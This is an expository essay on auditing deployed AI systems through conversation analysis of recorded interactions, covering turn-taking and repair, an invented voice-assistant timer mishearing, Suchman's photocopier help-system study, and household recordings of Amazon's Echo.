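# Auditing deployed AI systems by close analysis of recorded interactions

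## What conversation analysis is and how it could audit a machine

Conversation analysis is the turn-by-turn study of recorded interaction, where a turn is one party's contribution before another party speaks or acts. Analysts record people talking or working together, transcribe the recordings with timings to the tenth of a second, and use the details to work out how each party understood what the other had just done. Sociologists developed the method in the 1960s and 1970s to study how people interact with each other. Researchers have since applied it to people using photocopiers, robots and voice assistants, which suggests that it could also be used to audit an AI system from recordings of the people who use it.

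### Origins

Conversation analysis developed from ethnomethodology, the sociological study of the everyday methods by which people make their actions understandable to one another. Ethnomethodology grew out of the work of the American sociologist Harold Garfinkel in the 1950s. Hoey and Kendrick explain in *Conversation Analysis* (2018) that Garfinkel looked for social order in the procedures people use on the spot to make sense of their circumstances, rather than in aggregate descriptions of society. For example, people at a bus stop stand so that a newcomer can see a queue and join the end of it, and they do this without planning or explaining it.

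Harvey Sacks and Emanuel Schegloff studied under Erving Goffman, who had made face-to-face interaction a subject in its own right. With Gail Jefferson, they combined Goffman's subject with Garfinkel's interest in methods by studying tape recordings of ordinary talk. They treated talk chiefly as a way of doing things, such as asking, complaining or inviting, and secondarily as a way of passing on information. Researchers often call the joint tradition of ethnomethodology and conversation analysis EMCA.

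*AI in situated action* (Mlynář, de Rijk and colleagues, 2024), a review of 53 studies, reports that Garfinkel had recognised by the late 1960s that watching people use early chatbots such as ELIZA, a program that conversed through typed text, was a good way to study how they make sense of things. He published nothing on the subject, and the idea survives in archives.

### Turns, pairs and repair

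Anyone who listens to a tape of a conversation can notice that mostly one party talks at a time, that nobody fixes the order or length of turns beforehand, and that the gaps and overlaps between turns are nonetheless slight. In 1974 Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, accounted for these facts with a short set of rules. A speaker builds a turn out of units (a word, a phrase, a clause, a sentence) whose end a listener can foresee while the unit is still under way. At the end of each unit the turn may pass to someone else, and the following rules apply in order:

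1. If the current speaker has selected someone, for instance by putting a question to them, that person has both the right and the obligation to speak next.
2. If the current speaker has selected nobody, anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody starts, the current speaker may continue, and the rules apply again at the end of the next unit.

The ordering prevents the rules from selecting two next speakers at once. It also pressures anyone who wants to speak to come in at the first possible ending, before the current speaker carries on. That is why people so often talk over the last syllable of someone else's sentence, and why the overlap is usually very brief.

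Listeners predict the end of a turn rather than wait for a silence. Sacks and colleagues had direct evidence for this, because next speakers start on time, with no gap, even after one-word turns. Many voice systems instead use silence-based turn-taking, which treats a pause of a set length as the end of the user's turn. Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025), in *Everything Counts*, report that the most widely used conversational agents rely on this design. As a result, a pause for thought can end the user's turn mid-sentence, and an "uh huh" that meant "go on" can trigger a new reply.

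Many turns come in pairs, such as a question and an answer, a greeting and a greeting, or an invitation and an acceptance or refusal. Once someone produces the first part, the second is due, and people notice if it doesn't come. It need not come immediately. In one of Hoey and Kendrick's recordings, a man asks a friend whether they saw that the Yankees had not re-signed "Bernie". The friend asks "Williams?", gets a yes, and only then responds to the news with "Bad idea." A scoring program that compared each turn only with the one before it would not identify what "Bad idea" was a response to.

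Repair is what people do to deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, distinguished who starts a repair from who completes it. Speakers can start repairing their own words, typically with a cut-off or an "uh", and then they usually finish within the same turn. Listeners mostly have to wait for the next turn, when they can say "huh?", use a question word such as "who?", repeat part of what they heard ("all the what?"), or offer a guess that begins "you mean". These responses mostly leave the original speaker to fix the problem, so even repairs that listeners start often end with speakers correcting themselves. This is the preference for self-correction. "Preference" is a technical term here that describes how conversation is organised, regardless of what the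 participants might privately wish.

A repair that a speaker starts and finishes alone takes a moment, but one that a listener starts usually takes several turns, each of which requires the other party to cooperate. When the other party is a machine, an auditor would want to examine that cooperation.

### From recording to finding

Analysts prefer naturalistic recordings, which capture activity that nobody staged for the research. Hoey and Kendrick point out that field notes and memories leave things out, and that people's intuitions about their own behaviour often conflict with what they do. An analyst can also replay a recording slowly, many times. The datasets are small by the standards of computer science. Doctoral dissertations in conversation analysis have used 10 to 50 hours of recordings. When an interaction involves a device, the recording has to cover the device too. In *Conversation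 Analysis and the User Experience*, Woodruff and Aoki studied pairs of visitors touring a historic house with handheld electronic guidebooks. For each visit, they edited together the sound and video of the visitors, the audio that the guidebooks played, and the screen of each visitor's guidebook.

The next step is to make a detailed transcript, which marks pauses, overlaps, stress and, where there is video, gaze and movement. Gail Jefferson, who devised the usual symbols, called transcribing "just something one does to prepare materials for analysis" in *Glossary of transcript symbols with an introduction*. The choice of what to write down still matters. *Jeffersonian Transcription Conventions* (Clift, Kendrick and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a man called Tom says "Em", waits two seconds, says "Em" again, waits three seconds, and then says "EmiLY", with the last syllable loud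 and drawn out. Emily answers "What." If the transcript left out the silences, a reader could not tell that the first two calls had failed.

Transcribers traditionally time silences by counting under their breath at the speed of the surrounding talk, because a half-second silence means something different among fast talkers than among slow ones. Clift and colleagues cite a comparison with software that found Jefferson's timings were roughly 120 milliseconds too short, with a further shortfall of about 15% for every second. That error is tolerable for most purposes, but an auditor who wants to compare a user's pause with a voice system's silence threshold would need to time the pause with software.

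Analysts next examine single episodes, often in a data session, a meeting where novices and experienced researchers go over a short stretch of recording together. Ideally, they come with nothing particular in mind. Betz (2024) notes in *Data Sessions* that many published papers began with something people spotted in such a meeting.

Hoey and Kendrick work through one of these observations in full. Three friends are discussing a British television comedy, and Clara asks the other two whether they have seen the American version. Grammatically, the question calls for a yes or a no. Amelia says "Oh it is awful", and Clara agrees that it is bad. Hoey and Kendrick concluded that Clara's question had invited an opinion more than it had asked for information. They base this on next-turn proof, the rule that an analyst's reading of a turn must be supported by how the next party visibly treated it.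 Amelia treated the question as a request for her opinion, and Clara, who was in the best position to object, went along with it.

One episode could be a fluke, so the next step is to collect similar cases. Hoey and Kendrick found 27. They changed their description of the phenomenon during the search, because "have you had fried green tomatoes?" drew opinions just as "have you seen" did. They warn against relying on text searches. Transcripts spell words as they sounded, so a search for "have" can miss some uses of the word. A text search also can't find an answer that nobody gave, and the same is true of any keyword search of an AI system's logs.

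Some questions, such as "Did you see BBC Breakfast this morning?", seemed to fit the pattern but drew no opinions. Hoey and Kendrick compared this question with those that did draw opinions and found that it asked about one particular occasion, whereas the others asked about experience at any time. This difference explained the exception, and they narrowed the pattern to exclude questions about a particular occasion.

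The best-known deviant case is older and comes from Schegloff's *Sequencing in Conversational Openings*. His rule that the person who answers the telephone speaks first fitted all but one of roughly 500 calls to and from a police department. In the exception, someone picked up the receiver, a second passed, and the police officer who was calling said "Hello", after which the other party said "American Red Cross". Schegloff kept the call in the analysis, went back to the whole set, and concluded that a ringing telephone is a summons and the first words of the person who picks it up are an answer to it. On that account, the officer said "Hello" to repeat a summons that had gone unanswered. The new rule covered all the calls, as well as people calling out a name across a room.

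In *Reconfiguring HRI*, Pelikan contrasts this habit with experimental research on human-robot interaction (HRI), where researchers commonly exclude such cases as outliers. Pelikan's own example comes from recordings of German adults playing at home with Cozmo, a small toy robot. In one activity the robot scans a face and then speaks the person's name. Most people waited for it to finish, but at one dinner party a man called Ulrich did not. He had introduced himself twice and asked the robot's name twice without getting an answer he could make out. When the robot made a "ding" like a microwave's, he took the activity to be over, picked up his glass and asked the robot whether it liked the local beer. Cozmo spoke his name in the middle of the question, and nobody responded to it. Then it played an animation that its designers meant to express pleasure at meeting someone, which Ulrich translated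 as "oh yes", "full agreement".

An experimenter could reasonably have dropped the case, since the participant was distracted and the hosts of the party kept coming into the room and getting involved. Pelikan kept it and found that the robot performed the right actions too late for anyone to recognise what they were.

### A timer for fifty minutes

The following exchange is invented. A user is cooking, with a second person in the room, and speaks to a voice assistant on the counter. The right-hand column shows what a plain-text log might contain if the system produced it from its own speech recognition.

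| Line | On the recording (invented) | In the plain-text log (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user, facing the stove, asks for a timer for fifty minutes. | Request: timer, fifteen minutes |
| 2 | After 0.6 seconds the assistant replies, "Fifteen minutes, starting now." | Reply: fifteen minutes, starting now |
| 3 | Silence for 1.4 seconds. The user turns round to look at the device. | (no entry) |
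| 4 | The user says "fifTY", with the second syllable loud and stretched. | Request: fifteen |
| 5 | The assistant reports that fourteen minutes and fifty-six seconds remain. | Reply: time remaining |
| 6 | The user breathes out, says quietly to the other person "I'll use the oven", and sets the oven clock. | (no entry) |

Line 4 is much stronger evidence than line 2 that the assistant misheard the user. An analyst who relied on line 2 alone could be wrong, because the analyst might have misheard line 1. In line 4, the user repeats a single word and stresses only the syllable that separates fifty from fifteen, which makes sense as a correction of line 2 and as very little else. The correction also comes where one would expect it, since, as Sacks and colleagues observed, a speaker who finds that a reply rests on a wrong understanding has a motive to speak next and put it right. The silence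 in line 3 fits this reading but is not enough to establish it, because the user may simply have been stirring. Line 6 shows that the user did not accept line 5 as a solution.

Someone reading the log would find two requests and two relevant replies, and could reasonably conclude that the device set a timer and answered a follow-up question. The log omits the stress, the silence, the turn towards the device and the remark to the other person. It also omits the word "fifty", because it holds only the recogniser's output, so a reader can't tell from it that the device misheard. Log analysis, the systematic reading or automated labelling of a system's recorded inputs, steps and outputs, is limited by what was recorded.

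Next-turn proof works in both directions between two people, since each person's turn displays an understanding of the other's. An assistant's reply is weaker evidence of understanding. Rudaz and colleagues stress that simple silence-based systems have no sensitivity to the conversational norms people follow, so line 5 establishes what the user had to deal with but little about what went on inside the machine. An auditor can use the recording to locate the trouble to the tenth of a second, but would still need the system's internal records to learn whether the microphone, the recogniser or the dialogue software caused it.

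### What an audit looks at and what a benchmark measures

An audit of a deployed system systematically examines how it performs in actual use, against stated criteria and with evidence that other people can check. Conversation analysis is fairly well suited to providing such evidence, because a published finding usually comes with the transcript, and a reader who disagrees can point to the specific line.

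A benchmark compares AI systems by giving them the same prepared inputs and measuring how often their outputs satisfy a scoring rule. Using the same inputs makes the scores comparable, but it also means that the benchmark's designers decide in advance what the user says and when the episode ends. A speech benchmark could include a clip of someone saying "fifty minutes", and it would count line 2 as an error. It would not include lines 3 to 6, which happened only because of what the assistant did in line 2. A system could therefore score well on the clips and still be very hard to correct when it gets one wrong.

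Designers can add corrections to a benchmark once they know that corrections are a problem. Benchmarks are also better than close analysis at measuring how often a problem occurs. Twenty-seven cases, or the 60 that Schegloff has suggested are enough for a collection, can show how a kind of trouble arises and unfolds, but they are too few to estimate reliably how many users run into it.

Woodruff and Aoki's guidebook project, most of which took place between 1999 and 2002, gives some idea of what conversation analysis can show about a device in use. Analysing visits with a first prototype, the team found that visitors who listened together through the loudspeaker made room in their conversation for the guidebook's descriptions, much as they would for a person telling a story. The team then built a second prototype that let two companions share sound through headphones, and a new analysis showed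 that visitors still did this. But the team was studying its own prototypes and included a trained conversation analyst. Woodruff and Aoki say that professional skill in the method is best acquired through a long practical apprenticeship, so anyone who proposes it for routine audits has to allow for the time this training takes.

### Two meanings of failure

"Failure" can mean trouble that the participants themselves treat as trouble, or error by an outside standard, such as a fact, a medical guideline or the user's actual instruction. Schegloff and colleagues showed in 1977 that either can occur without the other in ordinary talk. One speaker says "the bell r-", stops, and starts again with "the doorbell rang", although "bell" was not wrong. In another recording, an Avon saleswoman says "which is the newest fragrances", and the customer says "uh huh" without correcting the grammar. Schegloff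 therefore says in *The Relevance of Repair to Syntax-for-Conversation* that repair is not limited to "independently establishable" error.

The same holds for machines. In the invented exchange the two meanings coincide, because the timer is wrong and the user objects. But if the user doesn't hear line 2 over the extractor fan and leaves the kitchen, the timer will go off 35 minutes early, and nothing the user does during the exchange will show that anything went wrong. A failure is visible if the user overtly reacts to it and invisible if, as here, the user does not. There can also be repair without any error by the machine, as when the assistant correctly says "fifty" and the user, because of the fan, asks "what?"

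Pelikan describes a case where it is unclear whether anything failed. A roboticist programs a robot to beep when its battery runs low. A passer-by finds it wedged behind a pole, asks "oh are you stuck?", hears beeping, takes this as a yes and lifts the robot free. By the designer's standard, the passer-by misread the signal. Pelikan would not call this a mistake, and treats it as one way people can interpret that sound in that situation. A designer might still want to know about it, since the battery is about to run out.

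So an auditor who relies only on next-turn proof will find only the trouble that users react to. To find the rest, the auditor has to bring in a standard from outside the interaction and defend it, which makes the work more like scoring a benchmark. The case for using conversation analysis as an audit therefore depends on whether close analysis of recorded interactions can find failures in deployed AI systems that benchmarks miss. A striking transcript doesn't show this unless the recording supports the claim that something went wrong for the people in it and the relevant test scores don't reflect that failure.

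## Suchman's photocopier study

In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), used conversation analysis to find out why people had trouble with a photocopier that was supposed to be self-explanatory. The report was her doctoral thesis and came out as a book in 1987. It is the founding study in the use of conversation analysis to examine how people interact with machines.

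### The copier and its users

The study began because customers had told Xerox's support staff that one of its large copiers was "too complicated". This puzzled the designers, because even the most complex copier is a fairly simple machine. Suchman spent about 20 hours in offices watching new users work from written instructions. They were visibly confused, but so was she, and she concluded that she would need video to understand what was confusing them.

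The copier in the main study had an "expert help system", a computer program that gave instructions on a screen. Its designers intended it to need no introduction, so Suchman filmed people who had never used it. She gave them copying jobs of a kind that had caused new users trouble, then left them alone. Because she chose the tasks, the recordings were not fully naturalistic, but the users decided what to do when they got stuck.

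Suchman encouraged people to work in pairs. One person can operate a copier in silence, but two people working together have to tell each other what they think the task is, what they have done and what should come next. In a 1986 talk, published as *Talk with Machines, Redux* (2021), she called this a naturally generated version of a "think aloud" protocol, in which test subjects voice their thoughts for a researcher.

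One job was to make four copies of a loose document of several pages. A harder one was to make five two-sided copies of a bound document. The copier could make two-sided copies only from loose sheets fed through its automatic feeder, so users had to lift the feeder out of the way, copy the bound document page by page on the glass, and then put this loose copy into the feeder to make the five copies.

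### How the help system inferred what users wanted

The program first asked the user questions on screen, such as whether the document was bound, how many copies to make, and whether to print on both sides. It treated the answers as the user's goal, selected a plan for that goal, and presented the plan as a series of instructions. It then had to infer the user's progress using only the selections made on the screen and a few physical changes registered by its sensors, such as a cover closing or paper going into a tray. It could not detect speech, read the pages, or tell whether there was a document on the glass.

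The designers got a surprising amount out of this. Each screen of instructions ended with an action that the machine could detect, and that action brought up the next screen. To choose the screen, the program started at the last step of the plan and worked backwards until it found a condition that the machine did not yet meet. For the first stage of copying a bound document, the steps were:

1. Set the control panel.
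2. Tell the user to raise the feeder.
3. Tell the user to place the original on the glass and close the cover.
4. Get the machine ready.
5. Tell the user to press Start.
6. Finish printing.

One pair noticed that their original was larger than standard paper and began the job again with a reduced image. The original was still on the glass and the cover was closed. The program had no record of what the pair had done, but the closed cover was enough to make it skip steps 2 and 3 and show the Start button, as one of them had predicted. This made it look as though the machine had kept track of their actions.

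Later on the same tape, the pair had finished their loose copy and were repeating the two-sided copying because the pages had come out in the wrong order. They left their answers unchanged because they thought of themselves as still copying a bound document, and the program again displayed the instruction to raise the feeder. They waited, then tried to get past the instruction by opening and closing part of the machine, which didn't work. Finally they went back to the question of whether the document was bound, and one of them said "Not anymore" as they changed the answer to no.

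### The four columns

Suchman set out her transcripts in four columns. The first records what the users said and did that the machine could not detect, and the second records the few actions it could detect. The third records what the machine did that the users could see or hear, and the fourth gives the designers' reason for it. The middle two columns contain everything that passed between the users and the machine. The outer two show how the users interpreted it and what the designers had assumed.

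The table below is an abridged paraphrase of her transcript of a pair making four copies of a loose document.

| What the machine could not detect | What the machine could detect | What the users could see | Design rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| | | Instruction to put all the originals in the feeder | Load the document |
| | A user puts one page in the feeder | Instruction to press Start | Ready to print |
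| The user looks for a Start button, and the partner points to it on the screen | The user selects Start | Four copies, and a message that the copies have been made | Job complete, so clear the feeder |
| The user asks "So it made four of the first?", looks at the screen and says "Okay" | The user takes page one out of the feeder | Instruction to remove the copies | Clear the output tray |
| The user holds page two over the feeder and asks "Does it say to put it in yet?" | The user puts page two in the feeder | Instruction to remove the original | Clear the feeder |
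| The user starts to read this aloud, and says the original has been moved and the second page is in | | No further change | Clear the feeder |

The two users thought the machine copied one page at a time, as earlier copiers did. Suchman found no evidence that either of them had read the instruction to load every page. The program required only that there be paper in the feeder, so it continued after they loaded one page. When the instruction to press Start appeared on the next screen, they took it as confirmation that they had loaded the document correctly. They pressed Start to get four copies of page one, and the program made four copies of whatever was in the feeder. The message that followed was brief enough to fit both interpretations.

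The difference began to matter when the user put in page two. The user saw this as the start of the next round, but the program was still finishing the first job, which required an empty feeder, so it displayed an instruction to remove the original. The user took "remove" to mean clearing page one to make room for page two, and had already done that. The user was now waiting for the machine to copy page two, and the program could not continue until someone took page two out.

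Suchman called this kind of trouble a garden path. The user makes a mistake, but the mistaken action has the same detectable effect as a correct one, so the machine carries on and its response hides the mistake. By the time anything visibly goes wrong, the cause is several steps back and the user may be unable to find it.

An analyst relying on next-turn proof would have missed this mistake when it happened, because the user was satisfied with the machine's response. Suchman could identify it because she knew from outside the interaction how the feeder was supposed to work. The recording then showed what the misunderstanding was, since "So it made four of the first?" makes sense only if there are more pages to come. Suchman acknowledged that the designers could have added a check for single pages, but pointed out that it would only substitute for what an observer learns from the users' talk,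 and that some versions of the problem would be harder to test for.

### One copy instead of five

In Suchman's other kind of trouble, the false alarm, the user has done everything correctly but expects a different result, and so concludes that something has gone wrong.

Two people who wanted five two-sided copies of a bound document had just copied the first page on the glass. A single sheet came out, correctly, because they were still making a loose copy of the document. They evidently had not taken in the explanation on an earlier screen that they would be making this loose copy first. The screen now displayed an instruction to open the cover and take out the original. "We're supposed to have 5 copies and we only got one," one of them said, and the other asked what to do. They were asking how to fix a problem, but the program could only display the next step of a procedure that was going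 well. Later they supposed the machine would produce the other four copies by itself. They waited 11 seconds and then decided they would have to repeat the procedure five times.

In both episodes, the help system would have passed a test that compared each screen with the state of the machine, since every instruction was the one the design called for. Suchman did not run such a test. She distinguished her analysis from the usual "operability tests" and said she was not interested in sorting users' moves into correct and erroneous ones. Her study shows how a system can work as designed and still leave its users stuck, but it provides no score to compare with the recordings and no estimate of how often users got stuck.

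### How users read the machine's replies

Users could go badly wrong because they treated each screen as a reply to what they had just done. Suchman found that they brought three expectations from conversation: a new instruction meant that their last action had been right, no response meant that it was incomplete, and a repeated instruction meant that they should either repeat the action or correct it.

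The copier could also repeat an instruction because the user had undone an earlier step, a reason that has no counterpart in conversation. Users who were supposed to slide the "document cover" shut sometimes closed the larger assembly that contained it. This returned the machine to its earlier state, so the program showed the instruction for opening the assembly. One user thought the change of screen meant they had closed the cover properly, although the partner objected, "I just banged it down." Users on at least three of the tapes got caught in this loop. Some escaped by rereading the instructions and noticing the real cover, which suggests that the wording helped cause the problem.

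Garfinkel had already shown how readily people find sense in replies. In one experiment, students put yes-or-no questions about their personal problems to a counsellor in another room, who answered at random. The students took the answers as advice. When two answers conflicted, they assumed the counsellor had learned more in the meantime or had some deeper purpose. Suchman used this result to explain the success of DOCTOR, one of Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA chatbot programs. Garfinkel himself designed scripts for ELIZA that he could disrupt to reveal how much the program depended on its users.

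In her 1986 talk, Suchman quoted Weizenbaum's point that ELIZA was built to conceal its lack of understanding, but would have to reveal a misunderstanding to get the information it needed to correct it. The copier's help system had the same difficulty, because it gave no sign of uncertainty when it showed the next instruction, whether or not the user had understood the last one.

### Plans as resources

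Suchman's larger target was the theory behind the design. Many cognitive scientists held that purposeful action consists of carrying out a plan, and that understanding what people are doing means recognising their plan. Suchman argued that plans are resources people draw on as they act, along with whatever else the situation offers, and do not determine what people do. A shopping list, for example, specifies what to buy, but not which aisles to walk down or how to choose between brands. She also compared a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can see it. Svein's *Planmessighet og hverdagsliv* (2023), a set of Norwegian teaching notes, quotes the 1987 book's conclusion that "it is wrong to imagine plans as controlling actions".

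The copier recordings support part of this argument. The plan controlled the program, but the users had to infer the plan from the instructions and sometimes inferred a different one. But the recordings can't show that every program based on plans would fail in this way. A program that kept a history of the session might have detected that the pair with the bound document had already made their loose copy.

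The best-known reply from cognitive science was Vera and Simon's *Situated Action* (1993), which addressed a group of theories that went by that name. As they understood these theories, symbol systems, which model thinking as operations on stored representations, could not explain human behaviour, and planning was irrelevant to everyday activity. Vera and Simon disputed both claims and offered a symbolic interpretation of situated action.

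The claim about planning is stronger than anything in Suchman's 1985 report, which describes plans as one of the things people use when they act. The disagreement over symbol systems is more substantial, and a study of one copier could not settle it. Suchman replied in the same volume of the journal, in *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (1993). *Situated cognition*, a philosophical paper on the dispute, concludes that Vera and Simon rebutted many of their opponents' claims but overlooked an important reading of the arguments. An auditor doesn't need to take a side, because they can compare a design's assumptions with what users did without a theory of how minds produce action.

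Suchman later turned from how people and machines communicate to how plans, schedules and instructions work when people make them in one place for use in another. Her lecture *Practice and its Overflows* (2011) gives an example from an airline's operations room, which she and her colleagues had studied in the late 1980s. A flight schedule held there because a worker called Rick did work that it did not mention. He had entered 17:15, the scheduled time, as the moment a flight left the gate, although the plane was boarding a couple of minutes late. Rick judged this close enough to count as on time and kept watching the plane through the window and on a video monitor. He also entered an estimated take-off time of 17:35, routinely allowing twenty minutes because the computer would otherwise issue an alert before he had the real time from the pilot.

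### What an auditor can reuse

An auditor can readily apply the four columns to other systems, but has to decide for each system which user actions belong in the first column and which in the second. A chatbot receives the user's typed words, so much of what the copier missed would move into the second column. What the user mutters to a colleague or checks in another window would usually stay in the first. To fill in the first column, the auditor needs a recording of the user as well as the system's logs, and putting two people at one screen is still an easy way to get them to talk.

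The fourth column may be harder to fill. Suchman worked in the same research centre as people who built such systems and could list the conditions that triggered each screen. An auditor of a voice assistant could likewise enter its silence threshold. A language model has no comparable list of reasons for its replies, so the auditor might have to enter the developer's instructions and the material the model had received up to that point.

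Auditors would still need to study the user's side of an interaction even if the system had better input. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a paper on language models, argues that exchanges with them remain unequal because only the human decides what a reply counts as and bears any commitment that follows. If so, the evidence of a reply's effects is in what the user does next.

To find false alarms, an auditor can look for places where users stop, start again or try to correct something while the system's records show normal progress. Garden paths are harder to find because both the user and the system carry on. The auditor has to compare what users say they are doing with what the system has registered, even where nobody complains. The auditor also has reason to check the records against the recording, since anyone who read only Rick's log entries would have concluded that the departure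 was on time.

Auditors also have to decide where an episode begins. Suchman stressed in the 2011 lecture that analysts draw these boundaries themselves and should be able to defend them. If a transcript of the garden path began when page two went into the feeder, the user would seem to ignore a plain instruction to remove the original. The cause appears only if the transcript goes back to when the user loaded a single page and the machine accepted it.

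## Smart speakers recorded in the home

A smart speaker is a loudspeaker with built-in microphones that people control by voice. Users of Amazon's Echo say a wake word, normally "Alexa", which is also the name of its voice assistant. The Echo then converts the words that follow into text, matches the text to something it can do, and replies in a synthetic voice. The basic model has no screen, so when a request goes wrong, the reply is often the only clue to why.

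*Voice Interfaces in Everyday Life* (Porcheron, Fischer and colleagues, 2018) reports on five households that each had an Echo for a month. Three were couples and two were families with two children. The team collected over six hours of audio containing 883 requests. Many of these requests belonged to one of 185 longer sequences, such as several attempts to start the same game. The households used a version of Alexa that predates assistants built on large language models, such as Amazon's Alexa+ and Google's Gemini for Home. Later teams who recorded Alexa in homes and public places also studied the older version.

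### A recorder that keeps the minute before

An Echo's stored recordings of requests start at the wake word. Porcheron built a separate device to stand near the Echo, using a conference microphone and a computer the size of a credit card. This device, the Conditional Voice Recorder, picked up sound all the time but kept only the last minute in temporary memory. When it detected "Alexa", it saved that minute and recorded one more, and it kept recording if anyone said the wake word again. Households could switch the recorder off with a button.

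In *Talking with Alexa at home*, Porcheron and Reeves (2018) explain that they wanted to capture the conversation that led up to each request. A Mother's Day dinner in a family they call the Kents shows why. The Echo is on a bookcase in the dining room. Susan, the mother, says that "in a minute" she would like to play Beat the Intro, an add-on game in which players guess a song from its first few seconds. Her son Liam says "oh no" just as Susan says "Alexa". She pauses for 1.1 seconds, then says "beat the intro". During the pause Carl, the father, says a quiet "yeah", and a moment later he points out that it is Mother's Day.

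A recording that began at "Alexa" would include Liam's "oh no" but not the announcement he was objecting to. If the recording also includes the earlier talk, an analyst can hear that Susan had prepared the others for a game involving the whole table, and that Carl was backing her against Liam. Porcheron and colleagues concluded that people have to justify their requests to the others in the room. They suggest that designers ask whether a command would be awkward to say in front of other people.

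The recorder handled some accents poorly, and the team had to adjust its sensitivity remotely. The team also found it hard to tell without video what else people were doing, although participants often mentioned it aloud.

In *First users' interactions with voice-controlled virtual assistants*, Barthel, Helmer and Reineke measured how many commands the Echo's log and the recorder each missed. They adapted the recorder to keep 90 seconds on either side of the wake word and put it in six German-speaking households for the first seven to ten weeks of use. In the one household whose recordings they had fully checked, they found 468 commands. The Echo's log contained 313 of them, and the other 155 were only on the recorder. The recorder missed 86 of the commands in the log.

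Most of the commands missing from the log were to stop or change the volume, and the Echo generally followed them. But people often say "stop" because the device has started playing something they did not ask for, so a log without these commands lacks some of the best evidence of trouble. The Echo did not respond at all to 50 of the 468 commands, and this number is probably too low. To remove false alarms, the team had discarded every recording without a logged command. If someone called "Alexa" several times, got no response and gave up, the team would have discarded that recording too.

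### Requests in the middle of dinner

Susan's first request to the Echo fails. She tells Liam to keep eating his "orange stuff", Carl adds "and your green stuff", and Susan says "Alexa" twice. Carl then adds "and your brown stuff" before she finishes the request with "play beat the intro". The Kents had owned the Echo for about a week and were already speaking in the gap after the wake word. Later, when their daughter Emma makes the request, Carl uses her 1.3-second pause to ask whether the game is really called that. In terms of Sacks and colleagues' turn-taking rules, the family treated "Alexa" as a complete unit after which someone else could start speaking.

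The family also helped the device by keeping quiet. Laughter died down when Susan began a request, and after one request everyone was silent for 4.5 seconds while they waited for a reply. Porcheron and colleagues suggest that less background talk helps the device transcribe the request, though they do not claim that the family knew this. Keeping quiet is an example of accommodation work, the adjustments people make so that a machine appears to work. A benchmark made of clean recordings of single requests would leave out this work because the recordings would already be quiet.

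People sometimes competed for control of the device. After the game, Emma says "Alexa", and Susan, who is looking up another quiz on her phone, tells her to hold on a minute. Emma continues more loudly with "resume music", and the music starts. The children had a running joke of playing music their parents did not want. The Echo correctly carries out a request that Susan is trying to stop, and this would pass a test of whether it follows instructions.

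### Five attempts to start a quiz

Emma then asks her mother to get "a normal quiz". The family makes five attempts:

| Speaker | Request | Change | The Echo's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susan | "set us a family quiz" | | It can't find the answer to the question |
| Emma | "set a family quiz" | Drops "us" | It doesn't have the answer to that question |
| Liam | "please set a family quiz" | Adds "please" | It couldn't understand the question |
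| Carl | "family quiz" | Drops the verb | None in the transcript |
| Carl | "enable family quiz" | Uses a new verb | It asks whether they want to enable "Neil Family Quiz" |

Susan shouts "YES!" After each of the first three replies, someone made the request again, which shows, by next-turn proof, that the family treated those replies as failures. The recording does not show why the requests failed. Porcheron and colleagues think the Echo probably did not recognise "set" as a command for starting an add-on. If so, its replies misled the family. They described the instruction as a question and did not indicate that the verb was the problem, so the first three speakers all kept the verb and changed something else.

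The team argued from these replies that the Echo is not conversational, although people use it in the middle of conversations. When one person gives another an instruction, the other can answer "are you asking me, or telling me?", and the first then has to respond to that. What a turn counts as depends partly on how the next speaker takes it. The Echo's replies referred to the family's instruction as a question three times, but nobody responded as if this had challenged what they meant. They treated the replies as faulty output and tried again. Porcheron and colleagues also point out that the designers had fixed the pattern of request and reply in advance, and recommend that designers think of their work as "request/response design" instead of conversation design.

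The argument about the family's behaviour is the stronger of the two, because anyone can check it against the transcript, and new recordings of a different assistant could overturn it. The point about fixed patterns depends on how this device worked, and is weaker for a language model, which composes each reply using the earlier exchange. All the fragments published in the 2018 paper come from the Kents. They were chosen to illustrate findings from all five households, so they can't show how common each practice was.

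### Replies that block or allow the next step

In *Progressivity for Voice Interface Design*, Fischer, Reeves and colleagues (2019) used the same recordings to study which replies helped users continue. "Progressivity" is the conversation analysts' term for people's concern to keep an interaction moving. They divided each exchange into a request, the device's reply, and what the user did next. In one exchange, a man called Rob asks for a radio station, waits 3.3 seconds, hears it start and says nothing more. The researchers took his silence as a sign that he had what he wanted. Only a minority of the 883 requests went this smoothly, although the paper doesn't give a figure.

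The family in the quiz episode could not move forward because the refusals were nearly identical and gave no clue about what to change. Even a vague reply could be more useful if it indicated the right kind of problem. When Rob asks for white noise, he draws out the word "start", and Alexa replies that it is having trouble understanding. He repeats the request with a shorter "start", and it works. The authors suggest that the reply led him to suspect his pronunciation.

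A wrong guess could also help. When Emma asks for Beat the Intro, Alexa asks whether she wants a station for "b b intro". She says no, and the exchange ends without the game starting. A measure of completed tasks would score this the same as a refusal, even though Emma can now tell roughly what Alexa heard and has some idea of what to fix.

Mavrina, Szczuka and colleagues (2022), in *Alexa, You're Really Stupid*, found a similar case in a German family's log. A man asks for the member countries of the WHO. The Echo mishears the abbreviation and replies only that it doesn't know about that. He asks what the WHO is and gets a definition of Browser Helper Objects, a kind of add-on for an old web browser. He then uses a full name instead of the abbreviation, though he gets the name wrong at first. They think the irrelevant answer may have given him a clue that the refusal had not.

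This only helps if the user can tell that the answer is wrong. In *This is not what we wanted*, Reeves and Porcheron describe a New Year's party at which Isabel asks for "some New Year's music" and Alexa announces a station for instrumental jazz. The log showed that the Echo had transcribed the request wrongly, but Alexa's reply gave no sign of uncertainty. Isabel could hear that the music was wrong, but she couldn't tell whether the device had misheard her or had heard her correctly and picked unsuitable music. To find both the failure and its cause, the researchers needed the recording of her request and complaint as well as the log of the device's transcription.

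At the same party, Nikos tells Alexa to shut up, and Isabel says, "Alexa, Nikos apologises for being so rude." Alexa replies "hi there", and the jazz keeps playing. Isabel was teasing Nikos, but a program labelling the log would count her apology as a request unless it could detect the teasing.

Fischer and colleagues propose that a voice system could assess its replies by what the user does next. A long gap, a hesitation or laughter might indicate trouble, and if the user says nothing more, that might indicate success. But Rob would also have said nothing more if he had given up and reached for his phone. An auditor would need to know what the device was doing during the silence and, ideally, what the user was doing.

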